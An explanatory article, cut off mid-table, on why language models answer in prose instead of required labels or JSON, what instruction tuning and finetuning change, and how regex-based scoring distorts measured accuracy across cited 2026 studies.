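# Why language models give descriptive answers instead of required output formats, and what finetuning changes

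## The difference between solving a task and answering in the required form

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt. A person can read an answer in any wording, but software usually accepts only a fixed form, such as one label from a list, a number, or a JSON object (a block of text with named fields). A model can work out the right answer and still fail the task because it replies with a sentence or an explanation instead of the label alone. Such a reply is a descriptive answer, meaning free prose in place of a fixed form, whether or not the prose is correct. Developers often respond with supervised finetuning, which is further training on example answers in the required form. If the model's score then rises, it may be solving more of the tasks correctly, following the required form more often, or both.

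For example, software security engineers sort threats to a system into six categories, known together as STRIDE. Microsoft defines spoofing as using another person's login details, tampering as maliciously modifying data, and repudiation as denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure exposes data to people who should not see it, denial of service makes a system unavailable to its valid users, and elevation of privilege gives a user access rights they should not have.

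Suppose a prompt lists these six labels, describes one threat, and asks for one label and nothing else. The threat is that a payroll application sends salary records to its server without encryption, so that an attacker on the same network can read them. The right label is "Information disclosure". (The task simplifies one that Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave to eight models.)

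### Four replies to the same prompt

The six labels are the task's output space, the set of strings allowed as answers. Strict scoring gives credit for a correct answer only if it is in the required form, while tolerant scoring gives credit however the model words it.

| Reply | Content | Choice among the six labels | Surface form | Strict scoring | Tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Information disclosure" | Right | Right | Bare label | Correct | Correct |
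| "This is a case of information disclosure, because the attacker can read the salary records." | Right | Right | Sentence | Incorrect | Correct |
| "Someone on the network could read employees' salaries on their way to the server." | Right | None | Sentence | Incorrect | Correct |
| "Tampering" | Wrong | Wrong | Bare label | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If a model gave four replies like these to four such prompts, its strict accuracy would be 25% and its tolerant accuracy 75%. Its format compliance, the share of replies in the required form whether right or wrong, would be 50%. But many tolerant scorers are simple programs that search the reply for one of the labels. Such a program would find the label in the second reply and nothing in the third, so it would report an accuracy of 50%. The third reply is then a parse failure, a reply from which the scoring program can extract no answer. A matching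 failure happens after extraction. If the reply were "Disclosure of information", a program might well extract the phrase but mark it wrong because it differs from the reference string "Information disclosure".

The middle columns of the table separate three things that a single accuracy figure combines. Content is what the reply gets right or wrong about the threat. The choice within the output space is which of the accepted strings the reply picks, if any. Surface form is the wording and layout, such as a bare label, a label inside a sentence, or a label in quotation marks. A model might also reply "Eavesdropping", which has the right content and is as short as a label should be, but is not one of the six accepted strings.

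Tolerant scoring treats the third reply as right on the assumption that a model able to describe the threat could also have named the category. That assumption is fairly safe for unencrypted salary records but weaker elsewhere, because the categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* states that the scheme is not a rigorous classification and gives the example of an elevation of privilege that leads to tampering. Knowing where one category ends and another begins is part of the task, and a description can leave that knowledge untested. A bare label, in contrast, can be correct without showing any understanding of the threat, since a model that picked among the six categories at random would be right one time in six, and its correct replies would look the same as informed ones.

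Researchers who study format also distinguish content from form. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) treat a format instruction as a constraint that a user can attach to almost any request, and they separate the ability to follow it from factual knowledge and skill. In practice, requiring a particular form can change the content too. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) report in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* that performance often drops when a prompt mixes the task with rigid formatting rules, which they attribute to competing goals.

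According to Microsoft, each STRIDE category has its own set of countermeasures, so an engineer can use the label to look up a remedy. A program can do the same lookup automatically, but only if the reply is the exact label. A sentence matches no entry in the table, so the program either stops or skips the threat. A security engineer may still reasonably prefer the third reply to the bare label, because only the third reply identifies which data are at risk and where they leak, and the engineer can check both against the real system.

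### How a model produces a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end-of-response token.

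For the payroll threat, the first token of the reply might be "Information", which begins the label, or "This", which begins a sentence. After "Information disclosure", the model might end the reply or continue with a comma or "because". It gives a bare label only if it starts with the label and stops right after it. The basic procedure doesn't compare the reply with the list of six labels.

The same answer also has many wordings, and they all draw on one fixed total of probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave the problem its name, with "computer" and "PC" as their example of two strings for one concept. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts a quantity on it. For an accepted answer ℓ, let G be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, ℓ included. The difference

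P(G | prompt) − P(ℓ | prompt)

is the probability that goes to the right meaning in a wording that earns no credit, and the sum of these differences over all accepted answers measures the competition. Suppose that a model gives "Information disclosure" a probability of 0.20, other phrases with the same meaning 0.50 in total, and "Tampering" 0.25. The right meaning has 0.70 altogether. A scorer that compares only the probabilities of the six labels would still choose "Tampering".

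### How training shapes the reply

These probabilities come from several stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in text from the web, books and code. This stage often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The resulting pretrained model continues text and has had no separate training in following instructions.

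*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a pretrained model with one that also went through the later training stages. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and assorted calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and added the dates of his two terms. The second answer is much better for a reader, but a strict scorer expecting "George W. Bush" would reject both because each contains more than the name.

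Instruction tuning is the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The training set pairs instructions with good responses, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the response count. For an instruction x and a response y, training minimizes

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which means raising the probability of each response token given the instruction and the tokens before it. The formula has no separate term for correctness. A token that carries the answer and a token that merely phrases it enter the sum in the same way, so the model learns the style of the responses along with their substance.

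Response style varies. In one sentiment example in Jurafsky and Martin, the whole response is "Negative". The previous year's draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), reproduces samples from Aya, a multilingual instruction collection. In one of them, the answer to a question about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia gives the name Salvador and also describes the city's founding date, cultural heritage and colonial architecture. A model trained on such a mixture learns from both bare labels and descriptive answers.

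In preference training, people or other models judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training raises the probability of the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgments and scores new responses during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without the second model. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, and that RLHF therefore tends to make models wordier. A rater who compared "Information disclosure" with two clear sentences about the salary records might well pick the sentences.

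RLHF is a type of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) according to each response's score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check of content, form or both. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a program can reward valid JSON, or a choice from a restricted set of phrases, without judging whether the answer is right. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open family of models, describes training with rewards from formal constraint checkers for instruction-following prompts and from strict scoring by exact match against reference answers for some other tasks.

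Task finetuning is narrower than any of these. It is supervised training on examples of one task, all with answers in the required form. For the STRIDE task, the data would pair many threat descriptions with one label each. The loss can be the same as in instruction tuning, but every example response is only a label.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). As Jurafsky and Martin explain, LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only two small added matrices, A and B. The model then multiplies by W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

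The term "base model" can mean two things in this literature. Jurafsky and Martin use it only for a model that has had pretraining but no instruction or preference training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for open-ended writing, uses it for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. The two kinds of model would probably fail the payroll example differently. A model with only pretraining might continue with a second invented threat, while an instruction-tuned model is more likely to explain the first. "Pretrained model" is an unambiguous name for the first kind. "Starting model" means the model that task finetuning begins from, whatever its earlier training.

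### What the evidence has to settle

How common descriptive answers are depends partly on which models and prompts are tested, and partly on how the scorer treats replies like the second and third in the table. Their cause is less clear. The many wordings available after pretraining, the full sentences in instruction data and raters' preference for fuller answers could each contribute. Difficulty distinguishing the labels could also contribute, since a model that cannot tell tampering from elevation of privilege may describe the threat without giving a label.

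Whether task finetuning removes the deviations is a separate question from whether it improves the answers. Suppose training turned the second and third of the four replies into bare correct labels and left the fourth unchanged. Strict accuracy would rise from 25% to 75% while tolerant accuracy stayed at 75%, so the whole gain would come from format. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives reason to expect a result like this, since it describes supervised finetuning as mostly eliciting and formatting abilities the model already has. Lambert partly agrees, but expects this to hold only for lighter training and rejects the idea that later training in general is superficial. Task finetuning is usually light, but its examples show which threats go with which labels, so it could also teach the model where one category ends and the next begins. Telling the two effects apart requires scoring the replies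 both ways, before and after training.

A model finetuned to answer every threat with only a label may keep doing so when an engineer asks for an explanation or another program needs JSON. This is called format specialization. Developers can also try methods that don't change the weights, such as a clearer prompt or constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. If one of these makes the original model produce the label as reliably as finetuning does, finetuning is justified only if it also improves the answers themselves.

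## Observations of current models: what the deviations look like and how often they occur

Failure rates published in 2026 range from zero to 83%. Both the models and the studies differ a lot, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task and how the study counted failures. Some studies count every reply that departs from the required format. Others count only replies that can't be parsed, so a correct label passes even if three sentences of explanation follow it.

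Six kinds of failure recur across the studies. The table illustrates them using the payroll threat and prompts that ask for either a bare label or a JSON object with one field named "category".

| Kind of failure | Example | What a simple program extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Description without a label | "Someone on the network could read the salaries." | Nothing |
| Label outside the permitted set | "Eavesdropping" | Nothing, or a string that matches no reference |
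| Added text around the label | "Sure! This is information disclosure, because ..." | The label if it searches the text, nothing if it expects a bare label or JSON |
| Wrong JSON key | {"threat_type": "Information disclosure"} | Nothing |
| Empty field | {"category": ""} | An empty answer |
| Reasoning that never reaches an answer | Several pages that weigh the six labels and stop at the length limit | Nothing, or a label that the model considered in passing |

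Of these deviations, only descriptions without a label and labels with added text are descriptive answers. Many studies count several kinds of deviation together, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that a model was too wordy.

### Descriptions and labels outside the permitted set

Pourhanifeh and colleagues, whose task the payroll example simplifies, tested eight models from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 8 billion parameters, or weights ("8B" means 8 billion). They gave each model descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and told it to list the applicable STRIDE categories "without any additional details or explanations". The researchers read the replies themselves and marked a reply invalid if they could not turn it into a set of STRIDE labels, but they accepted an explanation next to a clear label. Their invalid rate is therefore close to a parse failure rate and does not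 include usable replies that broke the instruction.

Some of the invalid replies described the threat or explained STRIDE in general, without giving a usable label. For a threat in which an attacker locates a phone by linking two of its identifiers, GUTI and IMEI, one reply called the identifiers "two separate and distinct threats" and said that neither belonged to STRIDE. Another listed the numbers 2 to 6 and then called spoofing a denial-of-service threat. Even a lenient scorer would give these replies no credit, because they seem to reflect a misunderstanding of the task as well as the format. Other replies named a network interface as the category, gave two conflicting sets of labels, explained spoofing but chose tampering, or consisted only of code. None of the replies expressed uncertainty.

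The researchers also varied the chat template, the markers that separate instructions, user messages and replies in a chat model's training data. Without it, the prompt looks less like the conversations the model learned from. Each cell in the table gives the share of invalid replies out of 60 sampled, ten per threat. "Examples" means the prompt included four threats with their classifications.

| Model | Template, no examples | No template, no examples | Template, examples | No template, examples |
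|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 10.0% | 26.7% | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |

The 8B models almost always gave a usable label, and always did with the template. For the two smaller models, the template helped when the prompt had no examples and hurt when it had them. This may be because the examples marked each category in a compact code such as "S{X}, T{O}", while the instruction asked for a list of categories, and a small model may have had trouble following both. Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest more generally that the smallest models lack the capacity to use examples. With only six threats, one threat can change a rate by almost 17 points, so the exact percentages matter less than the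 difference between the small and large models.

The researchers also limited each reply to 100 tokens. That is plenty for a few labels, but a model that begins with a long description may reach the limit before it names a category.

Another deviation appears on multiple-choice tests, where some models return a computed value instead of an option letter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Gemma 3 12B did this in 7.0% of its replies and Gemma 3 27B in 5.4%, while the rate stayed below 1% for the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. These are matching failures more than parse failures. A computed value can be correct, and a person could look up which option it belongs to, but the grader compared letters and marked all such replies wrong.

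Very small models often invent labels. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested 26 models of at most 4B parameters on 228 descriptions of sensor and city data.

The prompt listed the permitted subjects and data models and asked for one pair. In 124 of its 228 replies, Qwen2.5 0.5B got both parts wrong and gave at least one name that was not on the list.

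### JSON with a wrong key or an empty field

In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had five models extract facts such as sample sizes, countries and variables from 52 research articles. They gave the models either one article at a time or all articles from a field at once. Each reply had to contain a list under a specified key, usually "answers". The researchers counted a reply as broken if it lacked a well-formed, non-empty list under that key. Each rate below is based on 390 entries, or 130 for GPT-5.4.

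| Model | Broken, one paper at a time | Broken, all papers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 229B | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.4% | 16.9% |

Hardly any of these failures were descriptive answers. Of the 553 broken entries in the table, 419 had a wrong key, such as "result" or "data" instead of "answers", 132 had an empty list, and two were not JSON. A parser that accepted any key would have recovered most of the wrong-key replies. An empty list is harder to interpret, because the model may have found nothing to report. Empty lists were most common when the models received all papers at once, typically on the harder questions.

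In tests by Tan and colleagues, format compliance did not reliably predict which model extracted facts more accurately. They repaired the broken replies before scoring the content, so accuracy can be compared with format compliance. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. When the task was to pair each study population with its location, one paper at a time, the 122B Qwen scored 63.0 out of 100, the highest of the five models, and the fully compliant Gemma scored 45.0. On the question with the most fields, Qwen scored 24.0 and Gemma scored 46.1.

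*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* also asked for only a JSON object, with no other text or markdown (symbols that mark up headings, lists and code). The software ran in a JSON mode, a form of constrained decoding that favours valid JSON. Even so, Phi-3.5 (3.8B) produced unusable output for 190 of the 228 descriptions (83.3%), and CodeGemma 2B for 135. The paper attributes these failures to conversational prose, reasoning and markdown around or inside the JSON, and concludes that the models failed at the format rather than at understanding the data.

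The study's examples don't support that conclusion well. In one, Phi-3.5 misspelled the key "datamodelname" as "datamodellename", so the program found no value there. But the value, "WeatherObserved", was also wrong, because the right answer was a public transport service. In the other, the JSON was malformed and the partial subject was wrong too. Only two of the Phi-3.5 replies that the program could read were correct. A format error can therefore hide either a wrong answer or a right one. The study also found 117 replies, across all models, that gave the right answer but swapped the fields, putting the data model name under subject and the subject under data model.

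A reply can have every required part and still contain no answer. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a model that had to divide a total of 1.00 among nine classes for each image of bowel tissue. It failed on 764 images (7.6%) in the validation set. In 718 of those cases, it named all nine classes in the requested order but gave each one 0.00. At a second medical centre, 546 of 554 failures had the same pattern. The researchers could rescale the few replies that added up to the wrong nonzero total, but no scoring method can recover an answer from the all-zero replies.

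### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before the visible answer, and the steps and the answer often share one token limit. If the steps use up the limit, the reply is empty or incomplete. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports complete answers in only about 23% of cases for GLM-5.1 and about 80% for MiniMax M2.7. With reasoning switched off in both models and a higher limit for MiniMax, the rates rose to about 95% and 99%. Most of GLM-5.1's failures therefore came from the combination of reasoning and a fixed limit, and the model could give complete answers without further training.

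In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a reasoning model returned nothing in 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%). A rerun with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a retry at 8,192 still lost between 1.8% and 5.4% of the answers, depending on the condition. Longer or messier prompts tended to produce longer reasoning, so a limit that is safe for one prompt can be too low for another.

Much higher token limits reduce the problem without removing it. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, each model left less than 1% of attempts unanswered. On the harder competition problems of AIME, Olmo-3-Think 7B gave no answer in 9.0% of attempts, and Qwen3 8B gave none in 7.8% with reasoning turned on and 6.0% with it off. Even so, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on AIME from 19% to 72%. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, reports 17 replies from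 Qwen models that reached the same limit with a reasoning trace but no final labels.

When a reply reaches the length limit before the model chooses an answer, a scorer that marks it wrong doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer. These replies also need a different remedy from descriptive answers. A developer can raise the limit or shorten the reasoning, but examples of bare labels would help mainly if they also taught the model to reason less.

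### How often larger and newer models fail

Most recent models give a usable answer when asked to choose from a short list of labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the evaluator could extract one of four permitted labels ("no", "low", "medium" or "high") from 98.49% of all replies. An average like this can hide a single run with many unusable replies. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports 21 runs of instruction-tuned models with the same prompt and parser. In 20 of them, at least 94.8% of replies had a valid label, but in the other run only 57.7% did.

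In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to adapt laboratory protocols to new experiments. Each model attempted each of the 149 tasks ten times, producing 1,490 replies.

| Model | Misformatted replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (each) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 106 (7.1%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 10 (0.7%) | 0 |
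| Inkling | 28 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 62 (4.2%) | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 181 (12.1%) | 0 |

These figures are hard to compare with rates for labels or JSON, because the answers were free text and Sivakumar and colleagues do not define "misformatted". They also ran Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Inkling through an outside hosting company and gave them a different search tool, so some of the failures may come from the software around the models.

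The failures lowered the scores because each misformatted reply or refusal received zero. GLM 5.2 averaged 36.9% and came eighth of nine. Counting only valid replies, it averaged 42.0%, and it would rank fifth if every model were scored this way. The 42.0% may overstate GLM 5.2's ability if its misformatted replies were mostly on the hardest tasks.

Even models that never misformat a simple reply have trouble following several format rules at once. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 5,000 instructions with three requirements each, such as a ban on bullet points, a set of headings or a ban on closing invitations. Kimi K3 met all three in 82.8% of replies, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.0%, GLM-5.2 in 75.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 60.1% and Qwen3.5-9B in 51.8%. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer failures, since the benchmark leaves out the instructions that models found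 easiest. Two AI judges checked each requirement and agreed in 88% of cases, and people reviewed a sample of the disagreements.

No single compliance rate describes a model across tasks. Kimi K3 ranked first on this task but misformatted 4.2% of its laboratory replies. GPT-5.6 Sol misformatted none of its laboratory replies but missed at least one requirement in 18% of its replies on this task.

Gao and colleagues also recorded how each model answered the same questions without format instructions, which let them separate requirements that went against a model's habits from those that agreed with them. When Qwen3.6-27B received one requirement at a time, it met 86.8% of those that went against its habits and 91.3% of those that agreed with them. Habit seems to make a modest difference, though the two groups of requirements may also differ in difficulty.

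It is harder for a model to change a habit reliably than to change it once. Some requirements that went against Kimi K3's habits recurred across instructions, and the model met 80.2% of these every time they appeared. For sets of three such requirements, the figure fell to 50.0%. A developer who tests a prompt a few times could easily overestimate how often the model will follow the required format.

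### Model size, model family and cause

Within a family, larger models usually fail less often, as the Llama and Qwen figures show. Size predicts failure much less reliably across families. Gemma 4 31B complied fully in the scientific-extraction study, while a Qwen model four times as large failed in 42% of cases. In the small-model study, Gemma 3 270M never produced unreadable output, while Phi-3.5, with 14 times as many parameters, produced it for 83% of the descriptions. But Gemma 3 270M gave the same answer, a waste container, for 180 of the 228 descriptions and got only two right.

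Such counts show how common the failures are and which models are prone to them, but they rarely identify the cause, because models from different families differ at once in pretraining data, instruction tuning and preference training, and often in the software that runs them. The closest comparison in the threat-classification study is between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Both were built from the same pretrained model, but Foundation-Sec had further pretraining on security texts and its own instruction tuning. With examples in the prompt and no chat template, 41.7% of Foundation-Sec's replies were invalid, compared with none of Llama's. The difference must come from training after the two models diverged, but it could be due to either the security texts or the instruction tuning.

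## Audits of automatic scoring: how descriptive answers change measured accuracy

Most published accuracy figures come from a program that compares each reply with a reference answer. The program can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording, or give credit for a wrong answer. For some open models, the resulting error exceeds 30 percentage points.

### From reply to score

In the usual pipeline, the prompt tells the model to end its reply with "Final answer: X". A program then uses a regular expression (regex), a pattern for searching text, to find "Final answer:" and extract whatever follows. It normalises the extracted string, for instance by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation, and compares it with the reference answer.

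The table applies this pipeline to the payroll threat, whose reference answer is "Information disclosure". The last column gives the results of a more lenient program that searches the whole reply for the reference string.

| End of the reply | Choice of label | "Final answer:" pattern | Search for the reference anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Final answer: Information disclosure" | Right | Correct | Correct |
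| "The answer is information disclosure." | Right | Nothing extracted | Correct |
| "Final answer: This is information disclosure, because anyone on the network can read the salaries." | Right | Extracted, but no match | Correct |
| "Someone on the network could read the salaries." | None | Nothing extracted | Incorrect |
| "This is tampering rather than information disclosure." | Wrong | Nothing extracted | Correct |

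The lenient search finds two correct answers that the stricter pattern misses. It also marks the reply that chose tampering as correct, because that reply mentions information disclosure when ruling it out.

Real replies fail in the same ways. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, Llama-3 1B was given a passage about psychology and the question "What is the ISA?". It answered with one long sentence about Identity Structure Analysis and what it maps. The content was right, but the reply didn't include "Final answer:", so the program extracted nothing. In the other, Falcon-3 7B wrote the correct result of a geometry problem, 45, after "Final answer:", but it wrapped the number in the code for a boxed formula, and the program failed to match it with the reference.

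Lenient parsers often try several patterns in turn. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It looks for a number after "####", then for a boxed number, then for "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number in the reply. Fewer than 0.1% of replies remain unparseable. That low rate alone doesn't show that the parser extracts the intended numbers, because the last rule returns a number from almost any reply that contains one. For example, it would take 5 instead of 15 from "Each person pays 15 dollars, which is 5 less than before".

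In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) report a fault in their own scoring program. When it could not find a marked option in a multiple-choice reply, it accepted any standalone letter in the reasoning, so a capital "A" at the start of a sentence could count as option A. To check the extracted letters, they had the model continue its earlier reply from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". In two sets of replies to ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the continuation agreed with the extracted letter only 28% and 43% of the time, well below the 90% minimum they had set.

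### The audit of 36 models

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured these errors for 36 open instruction-tuned models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 English benchmarks. Six benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, four required answers from a given passage, and five were mathematics problems without options. The prompt allowed reasoning but required the response to end with "Final answer: X". Each model generated its most likely token at every step, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens.

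The regex program compared option letters exactly. For passages it used ROUGE-L, which measures the proportion of words that two texts share in the same order, and for mathematics it used Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are equivalent. The researchers compared the program's verdicts with those of a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which received the question, the reference and the full reply. The difference between the two accuracies is the scoring error, which they divided into losses from parsing and losses from matching.

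| Model and task type | Regex accuracy minus judged accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, passages | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | Down 1.5 |
| Llama-3 1B, passages | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | Down 1.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |

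Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 4B lost almost the same number of points for different reasons. On mathematics, Llama often left out the phrase that the regex looked for. It lost 30.4 points on average, with losses ranging from 10.0 points on the 2025 AIME competition to 73.1 on MATH. None of its AIME replies had an extractable answer, but a parse failure lowers the score only when the answer was right, and Llama solved few of those problems. It solved many more on MATH, where 92.1% of its replies were unparseable.

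Gemma-3 4B almost always included the phrase, but often wrote too much after it. In the payroll example, the extracted sentence "This is information disclosure, because anyone on the network can read the salaries" has 13 words, two of which match the two-word reference. The usual ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean of the share of the sentence that matches (2/13) and the share of the reference that matches (2/2). Here it is about 0.27, well below the audit's default cutoff of 0.5. A longer explanation lowers the score further, even if it is all true.

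Whether this undercounts Gemma's ability depends on what the task is meant to measure. The prompt asked for "the exact span from the context", so a sentence containing the span breaks the instruction even though the regex can extract the span. The 30.8 points are a fair estimate of how often Gemma knew the answer but didn't give it in the required form, though they would be misleading as a measure of reading comprehension.

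The parse failure rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a score is accurate. In the audit's most extreme case, SmolLM-2 1.7B on the easier ARC science test, the program extracted something from practically every reply but measured an accuracy 79.2 points below the judged one. Larger models are not necessarily scored more accurately. On multiple-choice tests, the Qwen-3 4B model lost 3.2 points, the 14B model 19.3 and the 32B model 23.8, nearly all from matching. Extra text or markup after "Final answer:" is a likely cause, since exact comparison accepts "B" but not "B) Salvador".

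Automatic scoring changes a ranking more when it lowers some models' scores much more than others'. On the passage tasks, every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model lost at least 12 points, so Gemma-3 4B fell only 1.5 places despite losing more than 30 points. On multiple choice, where the losses were uneven, Gemma-3 4B rose six places although its score barely changed, because the scoring program lowered other models' scores below its score.

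### How far to trust the judged accuracy

These estimates rely on Nemotron's labels. Eleven people independently labelled 3,212 replies, and their labels matched Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 disagreements. A third involved replies that could reasonably be labelled either way, and 22% involved long replies whose several intermediate answers led Nemotron to mislabel them. People misread the reply in 19% of the disagreements and Nemotron misread it in 17%. The rest involved fine differences of meaning.

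A 2.5% disagreement rate can't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, though it matters for small ones. On GPQA, Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points higher when graded by the regex program than when graded by Nemotron. The program may have accepted letters from replies whose reasoning supported another option, or Nemotron may have rejected correct replies.

### The linguistics olympiad

Newer and much stronger models also lose points because of formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unpublished problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Most tasks required a list of answers. The scoring program compared the lists by position, so one missing line could shift every later answer and cause them all to be marked wrong.

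The researchers wrote a parser that removed item labels and markdown, and repaired lists that the models had written as single-line JSON. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with a measure of shared character sequences.

| Model | Original score | After custom parsing | Tasks with the expected line format, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 92.9% and 100% |
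| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 92.9% and 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 92.9% and 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 71.4% and 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 | 64.3% and 92.9% |

Claude and GLM each gained about 14 points, and Gemini overtook GPT. The replies did not change, so none of these gains came from better reasoning. But with only 14 tasks, one repaired reply can move a score by several points, so the exact gains would probably differ on another set of problems.

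For five systems, members of the olympiad jury also graded the answers and explanations. Their scores ranked the systems in the same order as the automatic scores, but with wider gaps. Claude received 79.5 from the jury and 75.1 from the program, while the winning entry from a contest for small models received 5.9 from the jury and 19.8 from the program. The program gave weak systems partial credit for shared characters but gave strong systems no credit for a correct analysis in prose. The two scales measure somewhat different things because only the jury graded explanations, but the comparison still shows that automatic scores can be too high for some answers and too low for others in the same test.

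### Separating content from format in a change of accuracy

If a scoring program makes the same error before and after a change to a model, the error cancels out of the comparison. Chen and colleagues found an example when they rescored MATH answers with algebra software. Their original program, which compared strings, had wrongly rejected about 28% of the parseable answers. It had done so equally for first and revised answers, so rescoring did not change the measured effect of revision on content.

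Scoring errors don't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if the change being tested also affects how the model words its answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, measured accuracy before and after compression. On science and mathematics questions, the scoring program could extract an answer from 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's uncompressed replies, and compression raised that share by 38.7 percentage points. Any accuracy gain would partly reflect easier extraction. In 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, the program extracted fewer than 95% of the uncompressed answers, and the study does not report accuracy gains for those combinations.

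Chen and colleagues derived an exact way to separate the two effects. They applied it to self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback and may revise it. Let y₀ be 1 if the program marks the first answer correct and 0 otherwise, and let y₁ be the same for the revised answer. An unparseable answer always scores 0. Each item then falls into one of four groups:

- If both answers are parseable, the change in score is y₁ − y₀.
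- If only the revised answer is parseable, y₀ is 0 and the change is y₁.
- If only the first answer is parseable, y₁ is 0 and the change is −y₀.
- If neither is parseable, the change is 0.

Averaging over all items gives

change in accuracy = content + format recovery + format loss

Content is the share of items that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only items whose answers were parseable both before and after. Format recovery is the share that went from unparseable to scored as correct. Format loss is the share that went from scored as correct to unparseable, written as a negative number.

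In a made-up example with 100 items, 70 have two parseable answers. Of those 70, three change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

| Parseable answers | Items | Correct before | Correct after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 50 | 51 | Content: +1 |
| Revised only | 15 | 0 | 11 | Format recovery: +11 |
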